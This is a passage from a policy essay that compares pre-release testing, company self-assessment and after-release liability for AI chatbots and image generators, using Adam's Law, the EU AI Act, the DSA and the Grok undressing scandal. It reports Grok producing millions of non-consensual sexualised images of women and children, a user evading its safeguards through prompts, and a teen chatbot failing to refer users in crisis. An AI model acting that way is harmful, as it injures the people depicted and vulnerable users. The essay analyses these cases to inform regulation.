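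Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. This spares start-ups a heavy cost, but it probably also exempts many small companies that specialise in companion apps, the products closest to what the law is about.

The Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, receives a summary of each audit within 30 business days, with a company officer's confirmation that it is accurate. The Attorney General needs "cause" to get the full report, and the operator may black out trade secrets. The report then stays confidential, although the state can use it in enforcement. The statute gives no express right to demand the risk assessment itself, so public officials will usually see it only after an investigation or lawsuit has begun.

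Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a court treated all 100,000 young users of an unassessed chatbot as "affected", the maximum penalty for a negligent violation would be $500 million. Families can sue under the law when a child suffers actual harm from a failure in the crisis procedures, default settings, notices or limits on what the chatbot may say. Only public prosecutors can sue under it over a missing assessment, but families can still bring other claims, such as negligence.

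### What the critics of the Californian bill wanted

The bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. The bill had such broad support partly because lawmakers had removed parts of it.

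The version before the legislature in early summer required much more outside scrutiny. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), it required a risk assessment and an independent audit every year. Auditors' reports would go to the Attorney General automatically, researchers could study anonymised data from them, and the Attorney General would publish an annual report on the results. The final version included none of these provisions. Amendments made days before the final vote also narrowed the grounds on which families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to the governor that week, but that it was unclear whether this affected the text.

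The trade bodies had objected in their letter that audits need clear standards, and that none exist for a product's effect on children's emotions. They argued that researchers who have spent their careers on the subject haven't reached firm conclusions, so an auditing firm is unlikely to do better. They also pointed to Europe, where companies had spent millions of dollars on audits under the Digital Services Act and found that each audit ended just as the next began. TechNet, another industry group, complained that the state had no evidence yet on whether its 2025 chatbot law was working. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said that yearly assessments and audits would cost small firms disproportionately.

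Air fryers have settled engineering tests, but no equivalent test exists for severe emotional harm to a reasonable child, who might be 8 or 17. A government laboratory would have the same difficulty as a company, so the lack of a test doesn't favour companies over outsiders and is a reason to expect less from every kind of check on chatbots.

Another successful objection may have weakened the law more. Earlier versions required operators to consider "empirical data from actual use". The trade bodies asked how anyone could do this for a chatbot that hadn't launched. That objection is fair for a new product but poor for an update to a chatbot with millions of users, and most releases are updates. The final text doesn't mention usage data. An operator can therefore comply by running laboratory tests without reading its conversation logs, even though those logs are a large part of the reason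 for trusting the company with the assessment.

Several child-safety groups thought the bill was too weak from the start. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and Parent Collective would support it only if lawmakers added elements of a New York bill that built on AB 1064, a 2025 California bill. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging suicide. Under a rule like that, a company could not defend a dangerous product by showing that its paperwork was good. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the ground that it might amount to a total ban for minors, since almost any chatbot is capable of a harmful reply under some conditions. Adam's Law instead requires reasonable measures. Some of the slower timetable also had support outside industry. Oakland Privacy, which wanted the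 bill to cover adults as well as children, recommended audits every two years.

### How Europe supervises the largest models

The EU's AI Act makes the makers of models responsible for assessing them. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and sets stricter duties for the most capable ones. The Act treats these as posing "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. Their makers must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

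These duties are very general, so in July 2025 a group of independent experts completed a Code of Practice that turns them into procedures. Signing is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way. For a model with systemic risk, a company that follows the Code goes through these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that sets out how it will judge risks and what level of risk it will accept, and gives the framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
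2. It identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also consider others, and the Code's examples include child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.
3. It tests the model for each risk and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Independent evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.
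4. It compares the results with the limits in its framework. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, with its reasons for going ahead, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. In some cases it can send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later.
6. It keeps watching after release, updates the report, and notifies the AI Office of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

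The Code also requires the company to assign responsibility for this work to people within it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the process is sound. The company must give the people in those roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. These requirements matter because an assessment is of little use if the person who writes it has no budget for testing and no influence over the launch date.

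European officials therefore receive much more information than Californian ones do, at about the time of release, but they don't approve the model. The company sets its own limit for acceptable risk, judges whether the model is within it, and may launch before anyone at the AI Office has read the report.

The check on this is enforcement by the Commission. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Acting through the AI Office, it can now demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

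The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then, and that the office assumed companies had used the time to prepare their documents. Makers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their stricter duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could matter a great deal in a system that relies on companies' own reports, because an employee may be the only person who can tell officials that a report left something out.

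It is too early to say whether any of this makes models safer. Officials have started to check by sending questions, but the harder test will be how they respond to an unsatisfactory answer. The Code also leaves a gap for image tools and companion chatbots, because it deals with models and its four compulsory risks are mostly catastrophic. xAI signed the Code's safety and security chapter in 2025, but testing Grok's underlying model for those risks would reveal very little about its image editing.

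California has a lighter law for the same class of developer. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies building the most advanced models to publish a transparency report when they release one, and the largest must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks. They send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and employees who raise concerns have legal protection, as Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* explains. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking these rules or its own published framework, but the law gives it no power to examine a model. Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill the year before he signed this one. Under SB 53, outsiders mostly learn what a company chose to test and what it says it found, which helps them compare companies but is a weak check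 on any one of them.

### The Digital Services Act and new features

A feature inside a large platform comes under a different European law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess the risks from their service, including the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, gender-based violence and harm to minors. They must take reasonable steps to reduce these risks, keep the supporting documents for three years and pay for an independent audit every year. They send the results of the assessment to the Commission and later publish a version of them.

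The DSA requires a platform to assess its risks every year, and also before it deploys a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. Without the second requirement, a platform could add an image generator while relying on an assessment that was eleven months old. The assessment covers the whole system as users encounter it, including the interface, the filters and the audience, which the AI Act's rules for models largely leave out. The maximum fine for a breach is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

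As written, these rules are close to ideal for supporters of self-assessment. The duty applies before release and covers changes to existing products. Outside auditors review the work, and the regulator can impose very large fines. The social network X nevertheless added Grok's image editing, which users then used against women and children.

### X's risk reports and the Grok case

The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined the three annual risk reports X had produced under the DSA. None mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the platform. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that its controls were managing the problem, and classed the material's spread as a "low risk item". On the protection of minors, the reports concentrated on checking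 users' ages and on children's access to the platform. Age checks don't protect a child who has no account but whose photograph a stranger uploads.

This weakens the argument from knowledge. X knew that Grok was part of its service and controlled how it worked, but its reports included none of that knowledge. A company that writes its own assessment also decides what to cover, and leaving out the riskiest feature is easier than defending it. Vergnolle considered whether Grok is a separate service outside the scope of the reports, as X might argue, and concluded that each of its three variants is either part of X's own service or a related system that X should have assessed.

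Supporters' best reply is that the law was adequate but nobody enforced it. The DSA already required X to assess Grok, and any official could see the omission in the published documents. Vergnolle leans this way, and doubts that new provisions, such as the EU ban on "nudification" tools that took effect that same week, are a better answer than vigorous enforcement of existing ones. The written record has also helped, since it is much easier to make the case against X with three reports that leave Grok out than with none.

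In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X's deployment of Grok. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks, and whether X carried out the separate assessment that the DSA requires before launching a critical new feature. The case was still undecided in early December. Vergnolle wants the decision to state clearly what counts as a related system, so that platforms can't choose to leave integrated services out of their reports.

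The reply about enforcement is right about the law, but it helps supporters less than it seems to. They want the regulator to check companies' assessments, so if it doesn't, their scheme has failed. Checks can fail because enforcement is slow. An earlier DSA case against X, over matters including its blue verification badges, began in December 2023 and led to a €120 million fine in December 2025. Two years is normal for a contested case of this kind, but users of an image editor can do enormous damage in two weeks. Checks can also fail for political reasons. Vergnolle reports intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to scale back DSA enforcement, and a regulator under that sort of pressure can let a self-assessment scheme lapse by doing nothing.

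If enforcement comes only after the damage, the scheme has to work by deterrence. A company that would lose €20 million by delaying a launch, and expects a €200 million fine if caught, has a financial reason to wait only if it thinks the chance of being fined is above 10%. Most companies would think the chance is lower, because three reports left out Grok and no penalty has followed so far.

When a product needs approval before release, a slow regulator keeps it off the market and the company has every reason to press for an answer, whereas under self-assessment the product goes ahead and the public carries the risk while officials decide. A modest change would close part of this gap without official testing. Platforms could be barred from switching on a critical new feature until the Commission confirmed that it had received an assessment naming that feature. Clerks could administer this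 rule, and under it X could not have lawfully launched Grok's image editing without first submitting its own assessment of the risks. A careless or dishonest assessment would still get through, so officials would have to read the documents soon after they arrived.

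## The case for acting on uses and harms after release

Most people who would let companies choose when to release generative systems accept that these systems can do harm. They think that examining a product before release, whoever does it, misses most of that harm, because it comes from how particular people later use the product.

### Harm depends on the use

The best-known general argument for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but gradually and under ordinary laws.

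One of their examples is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. The attacker might ask a chatbot to summarise an employee's public posts and write a friendly, persuasive email that mentions them. Marketing departments ask for the same things every day. The requests don't include the attacker's plan, so a developer could stop the attack only by making the model refuse many honest requests too. Similarly, a test before release would show that the model can write persuasive emails but not who will ask for them.

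Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model. Email filters can catch suspicious messages, browsers can block fake sites, and suppliers of biological materials can screen orders. These defences work whichever AI model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

The argument applies to some uses of image generators too. A clothing company might put a consenting model in a new swimsuit, and a teenager might use the same instruction on a classmate's photo. The software can't detect whether the person pictured consented. But some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context, and a tester can look for those without knowing anything about the user. Paul Ohm, a legal scholar who reviewed the pair's work favourably for Jotwell in June 2026, reads them as opposing only overly aggressive laws against future catastrophes, not laws on present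 harms such as deepfakes. If he is right, their argument gives little reason to oppose a pre-release check on image editors.

Supporters also point out that most uses are benign. Suppose people make ten million edits a day with an image editor, and one in 1,000 is abusive. Holding the editor back for 90 days would prevent 900,000 abusive edits, but also more than 899 million harmless ones. This is a good argument against a long delay or a ban, but a weaker one against a one-week test that leads to a better filter, because the filter could stop much of the abuse and leave most other edits alone.

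### Rules that come too early

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a classification from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution apply before harm occurs, while liability and resilience mostly deal with it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly because the risks are so hard to establish before deployment. They prefer resilience, which means society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working.

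Resilience still involves a lot of preparation. The proposals for resilience include research on risks, early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and more openness from developers about high-stakes systems. A government that followed this advice would regulate AI companies quite actively, but it would not decide which products they could release.

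Supporters of acting after release worry that mistakes in early rules will be hard to undo. A law has to sort products into categories, and the first categories may be poor ones. If a law labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", it covers both a program that rejects claims and one that merely reads scanned forms. If a law holds the maker of a general model responsible for every use, the maker can't comply, because it can't know all the uses.

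The EU's experience gives some support to both sides. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and less than two years later legislators had to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. But the same amendment shows that early rules can be corrected, since it banned AI tools that undress people in photographs, which the original Act had not done.

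Narayanan and Kapoor object more strongly to licensing. They argue that criminals can ignore a licence, and that if only a few companies can get one, everyone depends on the same few models and shares their flaws. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting release gains little time. They object less to voluntary tests before release, which they think could give defenders time to prepare.

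They wrote the second essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their view of its risks. Thompson argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities its developers didn't expect, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations, which are slow to adopt new tools. They also admit that resilience requires patient work across many agencies, and that the US government is bad at such work.

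Resilience works much better against phishing than against fake nudes. A company can filter its email, but there is no obvious equivalent for a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake picture of her. Image tools can also reach a huge audience at once, as Grok's editing feature did on X, which leaves society little time to adapt.

### Parental controls instead of product checks

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has made a similar case about children's use of chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a need for effective rules. But Ambrose argues that many of the nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in American states by August 2026 copy measures that had already failed on social media. Ambrose opposes age checks for all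 users, restrictions on content, time limits set by law and bans for minors, and prefers parental controls, more research, industry standards and specific rules on matters such as conversations about suicide.

Its most detailed proposal is a "child flag". A parent setting up a phone could mark the account as a child's, and the operating system would pass the flag to apps and websites. Those with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. The parent would do this once per device, and chatbot companies wouldn't need to collect identity documents from everyone else.

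The flag is cheaper than the age rules in California's Adam's Law and protects adults' privacy better. But it works only if a parent switches it on, and the children in most danger may be those whose parents don't. It also does little for a lonely child who talks all night to a general chatbot with no age-restricted content. Parental time limits might help, but none of ITIF's ten headline recommendations would require anyone to find out how the chatbot behaves in such conversations.

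### Could Britain lose access to foreign models?

The British government has a different objection to testing laws. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such a law could mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models", the most advanced ones. In *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, Constantin (2026) also reports his view that rules with nobody to regulate are as bad as no rules at all.

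A foreign developer that disliked a British test could sell everywhere except Britain. British firms mostly rent foreign models through subscriptions and cloud services, so many industries could lose a tool at once. Britain might also lose the models it needs to find weaknesses in its own computer systems. The AI Security Institute sees American models early because the companies allow it to, and officials also worry that it might lose that access if Britain created a new regulator, according to the Guardian report that Constantin cites.

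Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee argues that AI won't spread through the economy if people don't trust it, so weak rules also have an economic cost.

The seriousness of Reynolds's warning depends on what the test would demand. Companies do sometimes hold products back. In 2024 Meta kept a new model that could handle images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Britain is a smaller market with less bargaining power. But companies would have little reason to give up British customers over a short test like the one they already accept from the institute. They would have much more reason to do so if they had to hand over the model's weights or wait indefinitely for permission.

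Reynolds argues against Britain acting alone, which is compatible with supporting testing. The government plans to seek international safeguards during its G20 presidency in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants these to include independent verification, as Business Quarter reports. The argument also does not apply to undressing apps, because the law would be intended to cut off access to them.

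### Examining tools that people use to speak

People use generative systems to write, draw and make films, so a government check on the systems could restrain lawful expression. Lawyers call a rule that stops expression in advance a "prior restraint", and American courts treat such rules with particular suspicion. The state has to convince a court that particular words or pictures were unlawful before it can punish someone for publishing them. An official who refuses a licence can stop lawful material too, and the public may never learn what it missed. When the US Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film-licensing scheme in 1965, it said that a censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and face prompt review by a court.

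Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples from computing. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. It passed only in a narrower form. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back those restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking possible.

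This objection is stronger against some tests than others. China's official standard includes a test of whether a chatbot damages the country's image, which involves judging opinions, whereas testing whether an image editor will undress a stranger does not. "Harmful manipulation", one of the compulsory risks in the EU's Code of Practice, falls somewhere between the two, because officials can disagree about whether something is manipulation or persuasion. A narrow list of prohibited outputs and a right of appeal would reduce the danger considerably. Democracies also accept some advance checks on expression. Britain, for example, requires an age classification before anyone can sell most films on disc.

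### What lawsuits can do

Existing law already applies to much of what generative systems do. Fraud law covers scams that use cloned voices. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger, under existing law, after its website chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. Defamation claims have been harder to win. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, who had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, and Walters had suffered no damage.

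Whether a chatbot counts as a "product" matters because in many American states the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let a mother's claim over her son's death proceed against the companion-chatbot company Character.AI. Conway treated the app as a product where the claim concerned defects in its design, but not where it concerned ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

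The EU has settled part of this question with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological injury. It also lets a court presume a defect or its causal link to the injury in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law.

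Image generators also raise the question of whether to sue the user or the company. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. The company said he had engineered his prompts to defeat its safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI was meanwhile defending a High Court claim in London over whether a developer is responsible for what its users make. Both could be responsible, since a developer's negligence would not excuse the user. Punishing one user also does not stop the next if the safeguard is easy to defeat.

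Another problem with lawsuits, which Shavell identified, is that some defendants can't pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Claimants against a bankrupt company usually have to share what is left with its other creditors, and a new owner can keep the technology in use.

### A duty of care with testing inside it

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes using liability to make chatbot companies act before harm occurs. Congress would impose a duty of care requiring them to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to children. Companies would show they had done so by evaluating their chatbots for child safety and publishing the results. If a child was hurt anyway, the courts would decide whether the precautions had been good enough.

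The group's reason is that companies can easily abandon voluntary promises. It says that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It adds that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. This is a problem for ITIF's approach, since parental controls on one chatbot don't protect a child who has switched to another with weaker protections.

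In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks OpenAI could probably have caught this under a law requiring risk assessments, and would have had to fix it before release. That seems plausible, because the charity found the failure by testing the chatbot from outside the company.

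The proposal starts from liability, the main tool of people who would act after release, but ends up close to self-assessment. Unlike Adam's Law, it requires companies to publish their results, so parents and rival researchers could check them. But "reasonable care" stays vague until courts have decided enough cases, so a small company may have to guess for years what the law requires. ITIF's complaint about ill-defined harms would apply too.

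### Deadlines for removing intimate images

A fixed deadline is much more precise. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made fakes. It also gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. Platforms have 48 hours after a valid request to take the image down, and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, enforces the deadline. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain has also enacted a 48-hour rule.

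Under this approach, a platform doesn't need to know which generator made the image, and the victim doesn't need to find or sue whoever made it. It also works on images from tools that no test would have reached, such as an open-weight model running on somebody's laptop.

But the deadline runs only from the victim's request. If a fake goes up on 1 March and the woman in it finds it and requests its removal on 22 March, a platform that removes it on 24 March has met the deadline, although the picture was public for 23 days. By then other people may have saved it, and a cropped copy on another site may need a new request. The rule can also restrict lawful expression, because the American law protects platforms that remove material in good faith and penalises them for leaving it up too long. A cautious platform will therefore remove some lawful images.

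Shultz and colleagues tested how well the EU's present rules protect women in politics. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with it, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's women. Only eight had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time, but 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to an undressing tool. Removal requests may be of little use against these pages, because the pages can invite visitors to make images that don't exist yet.

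The researchers conclude that Europe's rules act only after the damage is done, depend on victims to find and report the images, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites. They want regulators to act on their own initiative, and would impose duties on app stores, payment companies and web hosts. Most of these measures would still apply after release, but victims would no longer have to start the process.

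### The EU ban on undressing tools

The EU has also banned systems that produce certain outputs. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two clauses to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. They forbid anyone to place on the market, put into service or use:

- a system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent
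- a system that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material, unless a lawful excuse applies under national law.

The ban was missing from the Commission's proposal of November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces it to the negotiating position that EU governments adopted in March 2026, two months after the Grok scandal. Parliament approved the whole package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The rule was in force less than a year after the scandal, which is fast for a law but still a very long wait for the people in the pictures.

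A provider, the company that supplies the system, breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. Businesses that use a system break the ban only if they use it to make such material. The AI Act's rules for users don't cover personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude of a classmate is subject to criminal law instead.

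The first clause is narrow and doesn't cover cartoons, pictures made with consent, or realistic images in which the intimate parts stay covered. A tool that puts a stranger in a bikini is therefore generally outside it, even though many of the Grok pictures were of that kind. Legislators accepted that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and defended it partly by arguing that it is narrowly tailored.

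The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover, but the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million. An undressing app with a turnover of €1 million could face at most €70,000, which it might treat as a business expense. Fines are therefore least likely to deter the small operators that Shultz and colleagues worry about most, although authorities can also order a banned system off the market.

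### Does the ban require testing before release?

The two clauses don't require a provider to run a test, write a report or send anything to a regulator. But the ban applies as soon as the provider puts the system on the market, so the safeguards have to be adequate from the first day. According to the regulation's introductory recitals, which guide courts but don't create duties of their own, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material, including when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways.

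A company probably couldn't demonstrate this without trying the tricks itself. It would also need to test the system to know whether the prohibited outputs were "reproducible". The recitals appear to be written with such testing in mind, because they state that the ban on child abuse material shouldn't prevent legitimate compliance testing where national law allows it. For the ban on adult material, a company could test with photographs of consenting volunteers.

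In practice, then, the ban requires a careful provider of a general image generator to test it before release, but skipping the test is not itself an offence. A company that skipped it but had an excellent filter would not have violated the ban. Under Adam's Law, by contrast, an operator that lets children use its chatbot breaks the law if it doesn't do the assessment, however safe the chatbot turns out to be.

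European politicians have described the ban in both ways. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Belgium supported it as a means of "adequate ex-ante protection", or protection before the event. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, said it gave Europe "the tools to act" if providers failed to deal with harmful systems, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The Commission's guidelines could clarify what evidence a provider should keep, but they are still a draft open for comment until 8 January 2027, as Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports.

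Without a duty to file that evidence, officials will usually learn that a safeguard is inadequate when the pictures appear. If the ban had applied in January 2026, xAI would have had a strong financial reason to test whether Grok's editing feature would produce nudity before switching it on. If xAI had switched it on anyway, the ban would have let regulators punish the company sooner, but they would still have learned of the problem at about the same time as the public.

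## Whether image, video and 3D generators do harm that ordinary software does not

When accounting software fails, the person who loses money is usually the customer, who chose the product and can sue under the contract. An image generator can harm other people even when it does what the customer wants. A woman whose photo is turned into a fake nude has no contract with the seller, so most of the law on ordinary software does not help her. But people have been able to make such images with Photoshop since 1990, and no government tests Photoshop before it goes on sale. The argument for special rules therefore depends on whether generators have made this kind of harm much more common, or much worse, than it was with older editing tools.

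### How realistic the output has become

Without training, people mistake most generated faces for real ones. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested how often people could spot the fakes. Ordinary participants caught 31%, and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, caught 41%. Guessing would have caught about half. A few minutes of training on common flaws raised the figures to 51% and 64%. The faces came from a generator released in 2021, so the ability to generate such convincing faces is not new.

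People do slightly better with photographs in general. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 answers to an online quiz and found that 62% were right. Players did best with portraits and worst with landscapes.

Video has improved the most. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, could generate video with matching speech and sound, and OpenAI's Sora 2 followed that September with an app that put users' faces into clips. In January 2026 the video company Runway published a test in which roughly 1,000 people watched short clips, some real and some from its model, and more than 90% couldn't reliably tell them apart. Runway had an obvious interest in that result, and viewers have little time to notice a mistake in a clip of a few seconds.

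Interactive 3D "world models" are newer. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that the user can move through. It generates 24 frames a second in response to the user's movements and, when announced, could keep a scene consistent for a few minutes. World Labs' Marble, released that November, produces scenes that users can download and edit.

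Realism matters most for fraud and political fakes, which usually have to fool somebody, and much less for fake nudes. Grok posted its pictures publicly in reply to the requests that produced them, so viewers could see that they were fake, but the pictures still humiliated the women in them.

### How Grok came to undress people

Grok has a public account on X that answers users who mention it. According to Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, xAI released a "Spicy Mode" for pornographic content in the summer of 2025. In December it let Grok edit existing pictures, and X users could soon edit any image on the site with one click. The person who posted the image didn't have to agree and received no notice.

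Vergnolle cites internal documents, first reported by the Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team at xAI had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

Use of Grok's image feature rose sharply in the last days of December. On the 31st, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. Many users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis, and some requests were crueller. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, Grok accepted an instruction to add a swastika bikini to a photograph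 of a Holocaust survivor.

Complaining did not reliably help. The influencer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, publicly criticised Grok and was then targeted more. Users had Grok make sexualised pictures of her as a 14-year-old. Jaruszewski reports that, according to St. Clair, X took twelve hours to remove one of them. On 6 January, X's head of product wrote that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images.

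On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation on the site to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. On 14 January, 16 days after use took off, it added technical restrictions on undressing real people. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly refused requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

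### What the regulators did

Regulators in several countries reacted within days, but their powers were poorly suited to the problem. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). It could investigate X because users share content on it, but on 3 February it decided that xAI, which made the generator, was outside its jurisdiction in the case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Ofcom also planned its own tests of Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

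The British case then moved slowly. By 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and had reached no finding. It had set aside the duties on protecting children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

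The European Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act in January, partly because X's risk reports had left Grok out. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes a different theory, used by data-protection authorities, that turning an ordinary photograph of an identifiable person into a sexual image may be unlawful processing of personal data. Italy's authority issued a warning on that basis, and Ireland's and Britain's opened investigations. Ireland's is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the effect on people's data in advance. This is some evidence against the need for special rules, since data-protection law also covers ordinary software. Slow enforcement weakens this evidence, because it is as much a problem under data-protection law as under the Digital Services Act.

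Privacy International reports that governments outside Europe, including those of India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and the Philippines, investigated Grok, demanded removals or temporarily blocked it. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January.

### What was still online months later

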